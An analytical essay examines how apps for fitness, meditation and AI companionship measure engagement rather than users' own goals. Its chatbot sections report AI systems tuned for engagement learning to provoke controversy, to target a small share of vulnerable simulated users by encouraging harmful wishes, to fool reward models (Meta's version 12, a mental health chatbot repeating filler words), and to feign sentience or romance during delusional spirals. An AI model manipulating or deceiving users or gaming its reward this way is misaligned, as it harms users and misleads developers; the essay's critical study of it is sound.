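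On average, users weighed less, ran and walked for longer, and slept more in their last entries of each period than in their first. When they returned, they had lost some of that progress. Lin and colleagues conclude that people often leave because they have got what they wanted, and return after a setback or when they have a new goal. This probably describes some users, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people who exercise for a month can run further at the end of it, so their last entry would be better than their first even if they quit out of boredom. People who are gaining weight may also stop logging it.

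People started or resumed using the app 6 per cent more often than average in January and 14 per cent more often in June. Someone who runs outdoors every summer and stops each autumn may be happy with that routine.

Suppose three people stop using the app in September. One has reached the weight she wanted, one has stopped running until spring, and one has given up after missing her goal for a month. Thirty-day retention counts all three as lost users. It would also count a fourth person as a success if she kept logging her weight every morning while it went up.

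The same problem appeared from the first week in a study of Habito, an activity tracker that researchers built to find out how people use such apps. Karapanos and Gouveia (2026) report in *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions* that only 38 per cent of people used it for more than a week. About half of those who wanted to become more active but hadn't made a plan did so, compared with only 20 per cent of those who weren't thinking about changing and 20 per cent of those who were already active. The app had presumably failed to interest the people who weren't thinking about changing, while those who were already active may not have needed it.

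Between 60 and 70 per cent of Habito sessions were glances, typically about five seconds long, in which someone looked at the day's activity and put the phone away. People also waited longer between checks as they got closer to their daily goal. This is fine for a designer who wants people to walk, because someone who has nearly reached her goal has less need to check. To a company that optimises its app for daily sessions, though, she would look as if she were losing interest.

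The researchers also tried to make Habito more engaging by showing people new messages. People who saw one spent longer in the app and came back sooner, but they did not necessarily walk more. Gouveia, Karapanos and others later designed a watch face that showed only the past hour's activity. People who glanced at it and saw that they had been sitting still were more likely to go for a walk soon afterwards. In another project, people could set themselves very short goals. They started walking within a minute after 29 per cent of their ten-minute goals, compared with 9 to 14 per cent of longer ones. A glance at the right moment can therefore be more useful than a long session.

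Lin and colleagues suggest using their findings to increase engagement, such as by predicting who is about to leave and sending those people extra notifications. They also found that improvement is one of the signs that someone will leave soon. A company that followed the advice without asking why people were leaving could pester those who had just reached their goal. Some of them would probably welcome a reminder three months later to weigh themselves, since many people who return have put weight back on, but that reminder would not improve next week's retention figures.

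## Meditation apps: regular use and mental health

Meditation apps such as Calm and Headspace count sessions and minutes. Ten recorded minutes show only that an audio track played for that long. The listener may have been meditating, answering emails or sleeping. Many teachers also believe that people meditate badly when they are trying to achieve something, so showing users a score could interfere with their practice.

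### Non-striving and the case for structure

Jon Kabat-Zinn, who developed the eight-week mindfulness-based stress reduction course, gives a well-known version of this argument in *Full Catastrophe Living* (1990). He lists non-striving among the attitudes that mindfulness depends on. Someone who sits down determined to relax has already decided that something is wrong with how she feels, and she will keep checking whether the meditation is working. Kabat-Zinn had his patients name goals at the start of the course, such as less pain or lower blood pressure, and then told them not to try to reach those goals during the eight weeks, because he thought they would get closer to them that way.

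This argument against chasing results while meditating still allows for regular practice, and Kabat-Zinn's own course includes daily homework. A streak that records only that users sat down to meditate is compatible with his teaching, as long as they don't spend the session thinking about it. Asking them to rate the result is harder to reconcile with his teaching. Calm comes close to this with its mood check-in, which invites users to pick an emoji for their mood after a meditation and then shows them a calendar of their past choices.

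Huberty, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Mood Check-in Feature for Participation in Meditation Mobile App Users*, defend mood check-ins because meditation takes long practice and may give people little clear feedback along the way. A record of moods may help them notice small improvements and keep going. Duolingo's managers defend the streak similarly. Bowen and Beam (2026), in *Goal Setting and Anchoring Effects on Meditation Using a Digital Platform*, distinguish experienced meditators, who already trust themselves to practise, from less experienced ones, who need structure. That need seems to me a good reason for reminders and short courses, but a weaker one for mood ratings if beginners are poor judges of their own progress, as Thomason argued about yoga.

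Etkin found that a page count didn't spoil reading that people thought of as useful, so the risk may depend on why people meditate. Most Calm subscribers seem to want something useful from it. The survey *Characteristics and Usage Patterns Among 12,151 Paid Subscribers* (Huberty, Vranceanu and colleagues, 2019) found that 63 per cent had started in order to sleep better and 62 per cent to reduce stress. A counter may bother them less than it would someone who meditates for its own sake.

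### How many people stop, and why

Most people who install a mental health app soon abandon it. Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, used data from an independent panel of phone users to study 93 popular Android apps in 2017 and 2018. For the median app, 3.3 per cent of new users opened it on day 30. The median for meditation apps was 4.7 per cent.

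These figures count only people who opened the app on day 30. Someone who meditates every Tuesday and Saturday would not be counted if day 30 fell on a Thursday. If everyone who stayed with a meditation app used it twice a week, about two sevenths of them would open it on any given day, and 4.7 per cent on day 30 would mean that about 16 per cent had kept using it, which would still be a heavy loss.

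Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, surveyed 668 new users of Medito, a free app run by a non-profit foundation. The users came from 30 countries, and the app recorded what they did in the 30 days after they downloaded it. The median user intended to meditate for 300 minutes and completed 16, or about one or two sessions. At least a quarter completed nothing. On day 30, 16 per cent used the app. This is well above Baumel's figure, perhaps because people who fill in a long survey about meditation are keener than most.

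The minutes are probably a slight underestimate, since they include only tracks people played to the end, and Medito had a recording fault for part of the study. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap of nearly 300 minutes.

Adams and colleagues looked at which users stopped, but not at their stated reasons. Users who felt more ready to change or whose experience matched their expectations meditated more. People who were more distressed at the start meditated less, so those with the most to gain may have practised least. All these relationships were weak, and the main statistical model explained only 4 per cent of the variation in use. The researchers also conclude that short-term stress drives people to meditate while chronic stress hinders them. I'm not convinced, because stress was associated with less use when they considered it alone, and with more use only after they adjusted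 for several closely related measures.

For stated reasons, the best source is a public programme in California that gave nearly 100,000 people free access to Headspace, which has since added an AI companion called Ebb. Borghouts, Eikey and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Associated With the Use of the Mindfulness Meditation App Headspace*, surveyed people who had signed up, including 570 who had used the app and stopped. They could choose several reasons:

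| Reason for stopping | Share of past users |
|---|---|
| Already using other ways to support their mental health | 34.7% |
| Only wanted to try it | 29.3% |
| No longer needed it | 12.8% |
| Did not find it useful | 8.1% |

Borghouts and colleagues call the third reason "happy abandonment", and it was more common than finding the app useless. But only 3 per cent of the people they emailed completed the survey, and three quarters of those who did were still using Headspace. People who had tried the app once and disliked it had little reason to answer.

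*Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers* reports a contrasting result from a survey covering a wider range of treatments than meditation. Among users who had not finished their programme, or weren't sure whether they had, 39 per cent agreed that they had stopped because they noticed no effect, and 18 per cent because they had already got the effect they wanted. A third said they had got bored.

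Cost does not explain much of this drop-out, since Medito is free to everyone and Headspace was free to the Californians. Cost was, however, the most common concern about meditation apps among 434 meditators surveyed for *Situating Meditation Apps Within the Ecosystem of Meditation Practice*.

Companies and clinicians both want to reduce drop-out, but for different reasons. People who have stopped meditating are less likely to renew their subscriptions, which cost about $70 a year for Calm or Headspace. Clinicians worry that people are leaving before they have practised enough to benefit, but a clinician should be pleased when a patient recovers and stops, even though the company loses a renewal. Clinicians also have no agreed minimum for how much practice is enough, as Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026) note in *Engagement With Meditation Apps*. Many apps suggest as little as five minutes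 a day or give no guidance, while mindfulness-based stress reduction calls for about three hours a week.

### Attempts to keep people meditating

Huberty and colleagues tested whether the mood check-in that Calm introduced in October 2019 made people meditate more. They took a random sample of 1,300 people who had subscribed in the summer of 2019 and another 1,300 who had subscribed the summer before, and compared how each group's use changed across the same weeks of the year. They estimated that the check-in added about one session, or five minutes of meditation, over eight weeks.

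Nearly all of this gain came from subscribers who had rarely meditated before. That is odd, because the check-in appears after a meditation, so people who weren't meditating would not have seen it. The 2019 group also meditated more than the 2018 group throughout, and something else about the two years may explain part of the difference.

A bigger limitation is that the study analysed only how often and how long people meditated. The check-in also collected mood ratings, a crude measure of what many subscribers wanted, but the study did not analyse them. Huberty and colleagues, who are affiliated with Arizona State University and a research consultancy, suggest that developers could use the findings to "sustain their consumer base".

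Stecher, Sullivan and Huberty (2021), in *Using Personalized Anchors to Establish Routine Meditation Practice With a Mobile App*, tried tying meditation to something people already did every day. Arizona State University funded the trial, and Calm helped recruit subscribers who had not meditated for a month. The researchers randomly assigned 167 of them to three groups and asked everyone to meditate for ten minutes a day. One group was asked to do so after finishing in the bathroom each morning, people in the second chose their own daily cues, and the third group had no cue.

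The morning group did best. Its odds of meditating on a given day were 14 per cent higher than those of the group without a cue, and its use declined more slowly after the reminders stopped. But during the eight weeks of reminders, the odds fell by about 4 per cent a day in every group, to roughly a tenth of their starting level. The analysis included only 101 people, with 27 of the 49 in the morning group, because many didn't complete a later survey.

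The trial measured app use and habit strength, not wellbeing. Participants rated how automatic their daily meditation felt, and on average those ratings rose in all three groups even as the app's records showed them meditating less and less. A developer who relied on users' reports would have concluded that the habit was getting stronger.

Bowen and Beam, who are affiliated with Kent State University and Spotify, ran a much larger study on Spotify. In July 2025 they showed a pop-up question to 18,559 people who had recently listened to a popular meditation teacher's podcast. They asked two groups how many days they planned to listen in the coming week, with the answers in a different order for each group. They asked a third group how much they liked the teacher.

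Asking people to set a goal made no detectable difference. Those who saw the question listened on an average of 0.96 days over the next week, compared with 0.94 in the third group. Fewer than a quarter of them set a goal, and those who did listened slightly more, by 0.08 days, than people in the third group who had answered their question. This may just mean that people who bother to set a goal are more committed. (Choosing "0 days" also counted as setting a goal.)

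When "4 days or more" was the first answer listed, more people declined to set a goal, but those who set one listened on an average of 1.30 days, compared with 1.15 when the lowest answer came first. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers included people who had declined. A company that reported only on people who set goals would have counted listing the highest answer first as a success.

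Wellbeing was not an outcome in this study either, and meditation was only inferred from listening. Pressing play for a fraction of a second counted as a day of listening, but people do open meditation apps without meditating. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* cites research on an app called Mindfulness Coach, which found that some returning users opened the app but did none of the exercises.

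### Does more use bring more benefit?

Meditation apps seem to help a little on average. *The efficacy of mindfulness apps on symptoms of depression and anxiety* (Linardon, 2023) combined more than 40 randomised trials and found an improvement in depression of 0.24 standard deviations. By that estimate, about 14 people would have to use an app for one extra person to benefit. The advantage may shrink when the comparison group also gets something useful to do. *The effects of app-based mindfulness practice* (Lahtinen, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2021) compared an app with online educational material among 561 university students and staff. After four weeks, the app group was ahead by 0.16 standard deviations on both stress and depression.

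A newer meta-analysis, *Impact of meditation‐only interventions on university students' resilience*, separates live guidance from guidance that people follow in their own time, such as recordings. Live guidance reduced anxiety by 0.42 standard deviations compared with no treatment, while self-paced guidance reduced it by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. The first figure comes from just four trials with 284 people, and the two kinds of guidance had similar effects on depression. Still, the difference in anxiety is a reason not to assume that the results of taught courses carry over to apps.

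Usage figures may also make meditation look better than other techniques. Baumel and colleagues found that people who opened a meditation app spent a median of 21 minutes on it that day, compared with 4 to 8 minutes for apps built around mood tracking, education or breathing exercises. But time in the app is a poor guide to which techniques work. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, analysed 169 trials and found that mindfulness was one of the most common techniques, but that other techniques had the strongest links to improvement. These included activity scheduling, in which people plan worthwhile things to do. Someone might spend one minute in an app planning a walk with a friend, then an hour on the walk itself.

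Whether apps help is a separate question from whether using them more helps more. *Examining the Dose-Response Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Interventions on Well-Being* (Bowles, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on the second question. It found four experiments that assigned people to sessions of different lengths, and most detected no advantage for longer ones. But each experiment compared only two lengths, between 5 and 30 minutes, and none lasted more than two weeks. Of two meta-analyses of home practice during taught courses, one found a correlation of 0.26 between practice and improvement, and the other found no significant relationship.

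Results are usually more favourable in studies of how people choose to use the apps. In *Mind the app*, a two-week study of college students, more time on Headspace was associated with lower day-to-day levels of depression, anxiety and stress. In Huberty's 2019 survey, frequent users of Calm were more likely to say they had noticed changes in their sleep, stress and health, but the survey did not ask whether these changes were good. It also invited only subscribers who had completed at least two sessions in the past month, which excluded people who had given up.

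Even a perfect survey would leave it unclear whether meditating makes people feel better, because feeling better can also lead people to meditate more. In the clearest example, the Medito study, people with higher wellbeing on the day they downloaded the app went on to use it more. Measuring wellbeing only at the end of the month might therefore have made heavy users look better off even if the app had done nothing.

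Comparing each person's starting and final scores helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an app helps 300 of the 1,000 people who try it and does nothing for the rest. The 300 feel the benefit and stay for three months, while the other 700 leave within a fortnight. Use and improvement will then be closely related, and the company can truthfully say that its most loyal users improved the most, even though persuading the 700 to stay would help none of them.

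The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If people open the app mainly on bad days, heavy use will correlate with high stress even if each session helps, just as people who take more painkillers tend to be in more pain.

Bowles and colleagues designed a trial to avoid these problems. It assigns at least 688 adults to meditate for 4, 10, 20 or 30 minutes a day for four weeks and measures their wellbeing. The researchers predict that longer sessions will help more but that fewer people will keep them up, the same trade-off as in the invented example of hard language lessons. The main analysis includes everyone assigned to each length, so longer sessions will show a larger benefit only if their gains outweigh the effect of the extra drop-out.

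However, people can enter the trial only if they first complete at least four days of a seven-day trial run. Bowles and colleagues included this step because about 90 per cent of those who abandon such apps within four weeks do so in the first week. The step makes the results more precise, but they will apply mainly to people who were likely to persist anyway. An app company choosing a default session length for all its new users would also need evidence about people who might quit on day two.

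### Sleep, and people who no longer need the app

Many people use meditation apps to fall asleep. In the 2019 survey of Calm subscribers, 76 per cent had trouble falling or staying asleep when they started. Over half used Sleep Stories, which are recordings of soothing tales. Subscribers with sleep difficulties used the app more often than the others.

Minutes of use are especially misleading for sleep stories, which are meant to put the listener to sleep. Someone who falls asleep during the first 30-minute story may record 30 minutes of use, most of them while asleep, whereas someone who lies awake through three stories records 90. A team that chose stories by how long people listened could favour the ones that kept them awake.

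Nightly use is harder to interpret. Some people like a story at bedtime, and they have no more reason to give it up than to stop reading novels in bed. Others hope to sleep without help, so a user who cancels after two months because she now sleeps well has got what she wanted.

A company could ask new subscribers whether they want a nightly sleep aid or hope eventually to sleep without one. It could then gradually send the second group fewer reminders and, a few months after they leave, ask how they are sleeping. Some will want to come back. Among the Californians who had stopped using Headspace, 52 per cent said they intended to use it again.

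## Chai and Meta: chatbots trained to raise engagement

Calm and Headspace play the same recordings to everyone, but a chatbot writes each reply as it goes, so a company can train it to write replies that keep people talking. Chai Research was one of the first companies to explain publicly how it did this. Millions of people use its app each day to talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made those characters more engaging. The chatbot in the paper was tiny by today's standards, but the method still works with much larger ones.

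### How a conversation becomes a reward

Developers often improve a chatbot by paying annotators to compare its replies. They then train a reward model on these choices to score new replies. Irvine and colleagues thought this was too slow and expensive, and that annotators would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was, so they instead labelled replies by what users did next.

Suppose a conversation has *N* user messages, each followed by a reply. The "continues" label for reply number *i* is:

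*y*ᵢ = 1 if *i* ≤ *N* − *K*, and 0 otherwise

Here *K* is the number of further messages the user must send for the reply to count as good. If *K* is 1, only the last reply in the conversation counts as bad. The "not retried" label gives a reply a 1 if the user didn't press the button that asks the chatbot for a different reply. Irvine and colleagues also tried a combined label, which gives a 1 only to replies that pass both tests.

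In an invented example, a shy woman asks a mentor character how to make friends, and gets five replies. She asks for a different version of the second. The fifth suggests that she ring an old schoolfriend, so she closes the app and does. With *K* set to 2, her replies get these labels:

| Reply | Continues | Not retried | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
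| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (ring your friend) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The advice she acted on gets a 0 for "continues", just as it would if she had left in disgust.

One conversation makes little difference to a reward model, but Chai Research counted about 14 million retries and 6 million conversation endings a day. The model learns patterns from a large sample of these. If replies that send people off to do something else tend to end conversations, the model will learn to give those replies low scores.

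Once trained, the reward model estimates the probability that a proposed reply to a conversation would earn a 1. The chatbot drafts four replies and the app sends the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the chatbot itself, so it can only select replies the chatbot might have written anyway. Even so, using a reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies made the average conversation about 50 per cent longer.

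### Conversation length and retention come apart

Chai Research most wanted to raise thirty-day retention, which it calls its "north star metric". Measuring it takes a month, and a bad chatbot could drive people away in the meantime. Chai therefore began with a test that usually lasted twelve hours and measured the average length of conversations. Normally, a reward model went on to a retention test only if it beat the previous best on this measure.

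Irvine and colleagues then ran a 30-day test comparing three chatbots, each with a reward model trained on one of the three labels, with a chatbot that had no reward model. Each version had its own group of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

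These gains are relative, so if 10 per cent of users would have stayed without a reward model, about 13 per cent would stay with one trained on the combined label. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined label's lead over "not retried" could be due to chance, but its lead over "continues" probably isn't.

The label that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. In an earlier short test, "not retried" had lengthened conversations by 21 per cent and "continues" by 51 per cent, so Chai's usual screening would probably have dropped "not retried", which turned out to retain about twice as many extra users. Conversation length and retention are both engagement measures, and both are supposed to show that people like the chatbot, yet they rank the same reward models in nearly opposite orders.

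One plausible reason is that people also reply when a chatbot has confused or annoyed them. Fewer retries can't explain the difference in retention, because all three labels cut the retry rate by about 8 per cent. Training on whether a user would give a reply the full four stars had no detectable effect on conversation length, perhaps because 84 per cent of ratings were already four stars.

Chai's measure of conversation length also leaves out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half of them lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 per cent went past 500 messages and 0.1 per cent, or roughly 500 conversations, went past 5,000. A few conversations that long can distort an average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that the company's everyday measure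 left out the people whose use was most likely to be a problem.

Tuning for engagement seems reasonable for much of what people do on Chai. Chai Research says they come for conversation, storytelling and role-play, and someone who wants an exciting story and is still reading at message 60 has probably found one. Engagement is harder to interpret when the chatbot acts as a mentor. A shy woman who asks it for help with a phone call and is still typing at message 60 may be getting good advice, or she may be putting off the call.

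### What keeps people talking

A reward model that favours continued conversation can change what a chatbot says. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested almost the same label on BlenderBot, Meta's experimental chatbot. For each reply, they generated 20 candidates and picked the one a model rated most likely to get an answer. The share of controversial replies rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Human judges did not prefer the new replies to the old ones. Pang and colleagues suspect that the system was provoking people into answering.

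Pang and colleagues also tried picking replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words. This halved the share of controversial replies, to 8.5 per cent, and judges preferred the results. But they warn that avoiding controversy might also mean avoiding serious subjects, such as injustice. A companion tuned for joyful answers might likewise change the subject when someone wants to talk about a death in the family.

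Romance and claims of consciousness may hold people's attention too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which people became caught up in delusions. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50 per cent longer. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. But a reward model trained on logs like these would learn from the correlations, and could give high scores to declarations of love whether or not they caused people to keep talking.

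Averages across users can hide this kind of harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An A/B test that compared average satisfaction would have shown an improvement. The simulation made this targeting easier than it would be with real users, because the chatbot could read hints about which users were gullible.

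Tuning a chatbot is quite different from tuning a streak or a notification. Duolingo's notification algorithm chooses among fixed templates, so staff can read every one and delete any they find manipulative. Chai served over 70 million replies a day, too many for anyone to read. Duolingo's reminders are also separate from its teaching, so a notification that makes a learner feel guilty doesn't change the Spanish lesson. A chatbot mentor's reply both helps the user and brings her back, so tuning it to bring her back more often also changes the advice she gets.

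An aspirant relies on others for a sense of what she is working towards, so the advice may also affect what she goes on to want. A mentor could gradually persuade the shy woman that she is happiest alone with someone who understands her. A streak might make her feel bad about missing a day, but it could not persuade her of that.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has used a more elaborate process, called CharacterFlywheel, to tune its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. It developed 15 versions of the model behind the characters between January 2024 and April 2025, and made the process public in March 2026.

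Meta trained each version in roughly the same way. It collected conversations from users and its own testers, and annotators compared possible replies, mainly for how engaging they were. Meta trained reward models on these choices. The system then drafted several replies to each of many conversations, and Meta trained the chatbot on the ones that scored highest, a step called fine-tuning. Meta then used reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Unlike Chai's selection among drafts, this changes the chatbot itself. Finally, Meta ran a week-long A/B test of the new version against the current one, and used conversations with the new version as data for the next round.

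Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, but decided that they were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained on those signals learns to reward pleasantries. Meta's engineers therefore considered it unsafe to optimise hard for a label much like Chai's, which was a bad guide to the quality of a reply. They used the models' predictions only as extra scores when choosing examples for fine-tuning.

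The weekly tests used two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters, counting those who never did. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at least once. Suppose a group has four people:

| Person | Days active | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 70 |
| Ben | 3 | 20 |
| Cara | 4 | 10 |
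| Dev | 0 | 0 |

They were active on 14 of a possible 28 days, so breadth is 50 per cent. The three who took part sent 100 messages, so depth is about 33. If a new version discouraged Cara from taking part at all, depth would rise to 45 even though nobody sent more messages. Breadth would fall to 36 per cent, so Meta has good reason to look at both measures.

Meta reported that seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8 per cent, from version 14, and the largest in depth was 19.4 per cent, from version 13. Some of the gains came from changes other than better conversation. Version 10 let characters decide when to send a picture, which, together with other changes, raised breadth by 2.1 per cent.

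Meta describes providing "social value to the user" as a primary objective, but none of the results it lists for the 15 versions measures whether users became less lonely, happier or better at anything. The closest is "positive sentiment", the share of the chatbot's replies, rather than the users' messages, that another AI model judged positive in tone. This share rose from 47 to 63 per cent over the first eight versions.

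Some of what Meta tracked could still help people with goals of their own. Between versions 2 and 8, the rate at which characters violated the instructions that defined them fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. Someone who sets up a strict running coach would presumably want it to stay strict. Meta also tried to make its characters less preachy. Most people would welcome that, but a judge might mark down a coach as preachy for reminding someone of a promise she had made to herself.

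Meta also has substantial safety checks. Automatic classifiers screen characters when people create or change them, and the system does not publish any that fail a required rule. It also blocks unsafe messages from users and unsafe replies from characters. Human reviewers check uncertain cases and characters that users report. A new version goes live only after automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

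These checks are good at catching a dangerous reply, but they can miss a harmful habit made up of harmless replies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) makes this argument about safety checks in general. It links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. It also notes that how long and how often someone uses a companion can't show whether it is replacing that contact. If the shy woman spends every evening discussing friendship with a kind and sensible character, each conversation could pass every check.

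### How version 12 fooled the reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of judged replies and is most reliable on replies that resemble them. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give the replies that score highest. If this training goes on long enough, the chatbot tends to give replies that the reward model overrates. This is called reward-model overfitting, and it is a form of Goodhart's law.

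Meta's reward models were fairly easy to fool. The latest agreed with annotators about 65 per cent of the time on replies from live chats, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Earlier versions did little better than guessing on batches of such chats collected after they were trained, so Meta kept retraining them on new data.

Version 12, released in November 2024, was the clearest failure. Before each release, Meta calculated how often its reward models scored the new version's replies above the old version's. The table gives these win rates for one reward model trained on users' conversations and another trained on internal ones.

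| Version | Win rate, user model | Win rate, internal model | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The first reward model rated version 12 the best yet. But in the A/B test it didn't bring people back on more days, and the people who used it used it less. This fall in depth is only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −5.6 to −0.2 per cent, but it was still a big disappointment after the previous version's 18.2 per cent gain.

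Meta responded by aiming for win rates of about 60 per cent and treating anything above 65 per cent as a warning. That rule looks too simple, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65 per cent on the user model and were among the most successful. Meta's other warning sign, a disagreement between the two reward models, fits the table better, since only version 12 won easily on users' conversations but lost on internal ones. However, one clear failure is not enough evidence to judge how reliable either sign is.

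*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of training Ash, a mental health chatbot, to raise a combined score for users' predicted behaviour. In simulated conversations, one method produced a chatbot that kept repeating a meaningless filler word, yet its predicted retention was high. Reinforcement learning lengthened the replies from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward can be safe for choosing among drafts but unsafe for training. Chai's method is therefore less risky in one respect, because choosing among drafts can't make a chatbot send nonsense that it never drafts.

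### Testing against the user's own goal

Meta caught the problem with version 12 because its A/B test measured engagement directly, whereas the reward model's score was only a proxy for it. But engagement is itself a proxy for whatever users hope to get from a character, and Meta had no test for that. A version that raised breadth by 8 per cent while making people lonelier would have counted as a success.

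Catching that error would take a measure of the user's goal that doesn't depend on how much she uses the chatbot. Ash, a chatbot developed by Slingshot AI, shows how limited a measure retention is. Slingshot trains it on a mixture of 26 signals, including whether users gain an insight, commit to a change, express appreciation or come back. Zhu and colleagues tested parts of the mixture separately in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only to get users to agree produced 95 per cent of the full mixture's gain in predicted retention. Choosing them only for signs of therapeutic progress gave users more insights but hardly moved predicted retention, and it also made users express more negative feelings. A company that looked only at retention would barely be able to tell a chatbot that used the full mixture from one that only sought users' agreement.

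Zhu and colleagues measured therapeutic signals as well as retention, and in a live test their final version improved retention and several of those signals. But the signals are things people say in the chat, and someone can say every night that she is going to change without changing. The researchers did not use depression scores, because many users won't fill in questionnaires and those who drop out differ from those who stay. They point out that heavier users of Ash improve more, but, as with meditation apps, people who were already improving may have stayed longer.

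*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that could detect this error. The researchers adjusted one chatbot's internal workings so that it encouraged a relationship more or less strongly, through warmth, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after.

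In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, the relationship-seeking chatbots left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. But the two kinds of chatbot had no discernibly different effect on emotional or social health. The trial was large enough to detect even a small benefit to emotional health, since the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

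The timing matters for Meta's method because a week-long test with new users would mostly have picked up the early appeal and missed how much of it wore off. Denton, Davani and colleagues argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that this is a general weakness of current training. The comfort of a companion shows up immediately in ratings and engagement, but it is much harder for developers to see how the companion affects someone's other relationships.

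Kirk and colleagues studied ordinary adults who had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and most weren't using it to pursue a particular ambition. Their trial also can't show which version people would have kept using by choice. Researchers testing a self-improvement companion would need to ask people at the start what they wanted and, as in the experiment suggested for Duolingo, follow up with those who quit. They might ask the shy woman after three months how many friends she had seen in the past fortnight. Meta assigns users to different versions at random, usually with a tenth of its traffic on each, so it already has the hardest part of such a trial in place. It would have to keep the groups separate for months instead of a week.

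## AI coaches and companions: promises of growth and replies to goodbyes

Replika, one of the oldest AI companions, promises a better life away from the screen, which Meta's tests left out. Its chief executive, Dmytro Klochko (2026), writes in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* that the company wants to help each user "flourish in real life", with strong relationships, better health and a sense of meaning. He describes the aim as becoming "just more yourself" rather than a better version of yourself. That might disappoint an aspirant, who hopes to become someone she isn't yet.

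Replika's App Store listing, under Health & Fitness, makes more practical promises. It offers to nudge users to reconnect with a friend, start a hobby they keep postponing or take a walk instead of doomscrolling, and it promises that the right AI "doesn't keep you in". The app remembers users' plans and messages them to follow up, even when they haven't opened it. Such a message could get someone out for a walk or just bring her back to the app, but an engagement log would record only her return to the app.

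Klochko names no measure of whether Replika helps its users. He cites the number of users, which the company now puts at over 42 million, and refers to research at Stanford and Harvard. He also quotes two users from published studies who felt that Replika had helped them. Their accounts are some evidence that it can help, but they don't show how often it does. The company may track other things privately, so none of this shows that it tunes Replika for engagement.

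Replika could test the promise with a follow-up like the one suggested above for Meta's characters, first asking new users which friend or hobby they had neglected. Klochko once talked with his Replika about Fleetwood Mac's *Rumours* for a few hours, then went out and got the album. The app's logs would show how long they talked, but not that he got the album afterward. Duolingo discloses a little more about its AI conversation partner. It reports how much learners speak to it, which is at least a measure of practice.

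### Return visits to an AI coach

Mental is an app aimed mainly at men, with an AI coach that offers help with stress and discipline. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, by McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, analysed 59,602 sessions with this coach by 5,082 paying subscribers in the United States. When they joined, 90 per cent of those who answered the question said they wanted to be more disciplined, but the study did not measure whether their discipline improved.

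It did measure satisfaction and return visits. Users gave sessions an average of 4.5 stars out of 5, and they came back for another after 92.6 per cent of sessions, but 31 per cent of subscribers completed only one.

These two figures are compatible because the first counts sessions and the second counts people. Suppose one man tries the coach once and quits, while another uses it 99 times. The second man comes back after every session but his last, so the return rate is 98 out of 100 sessions, even though half the customers quit after one. At Mental, a quarter of subscribers completed ten or more sessions, and their sessions dominate the return rate in the same way.

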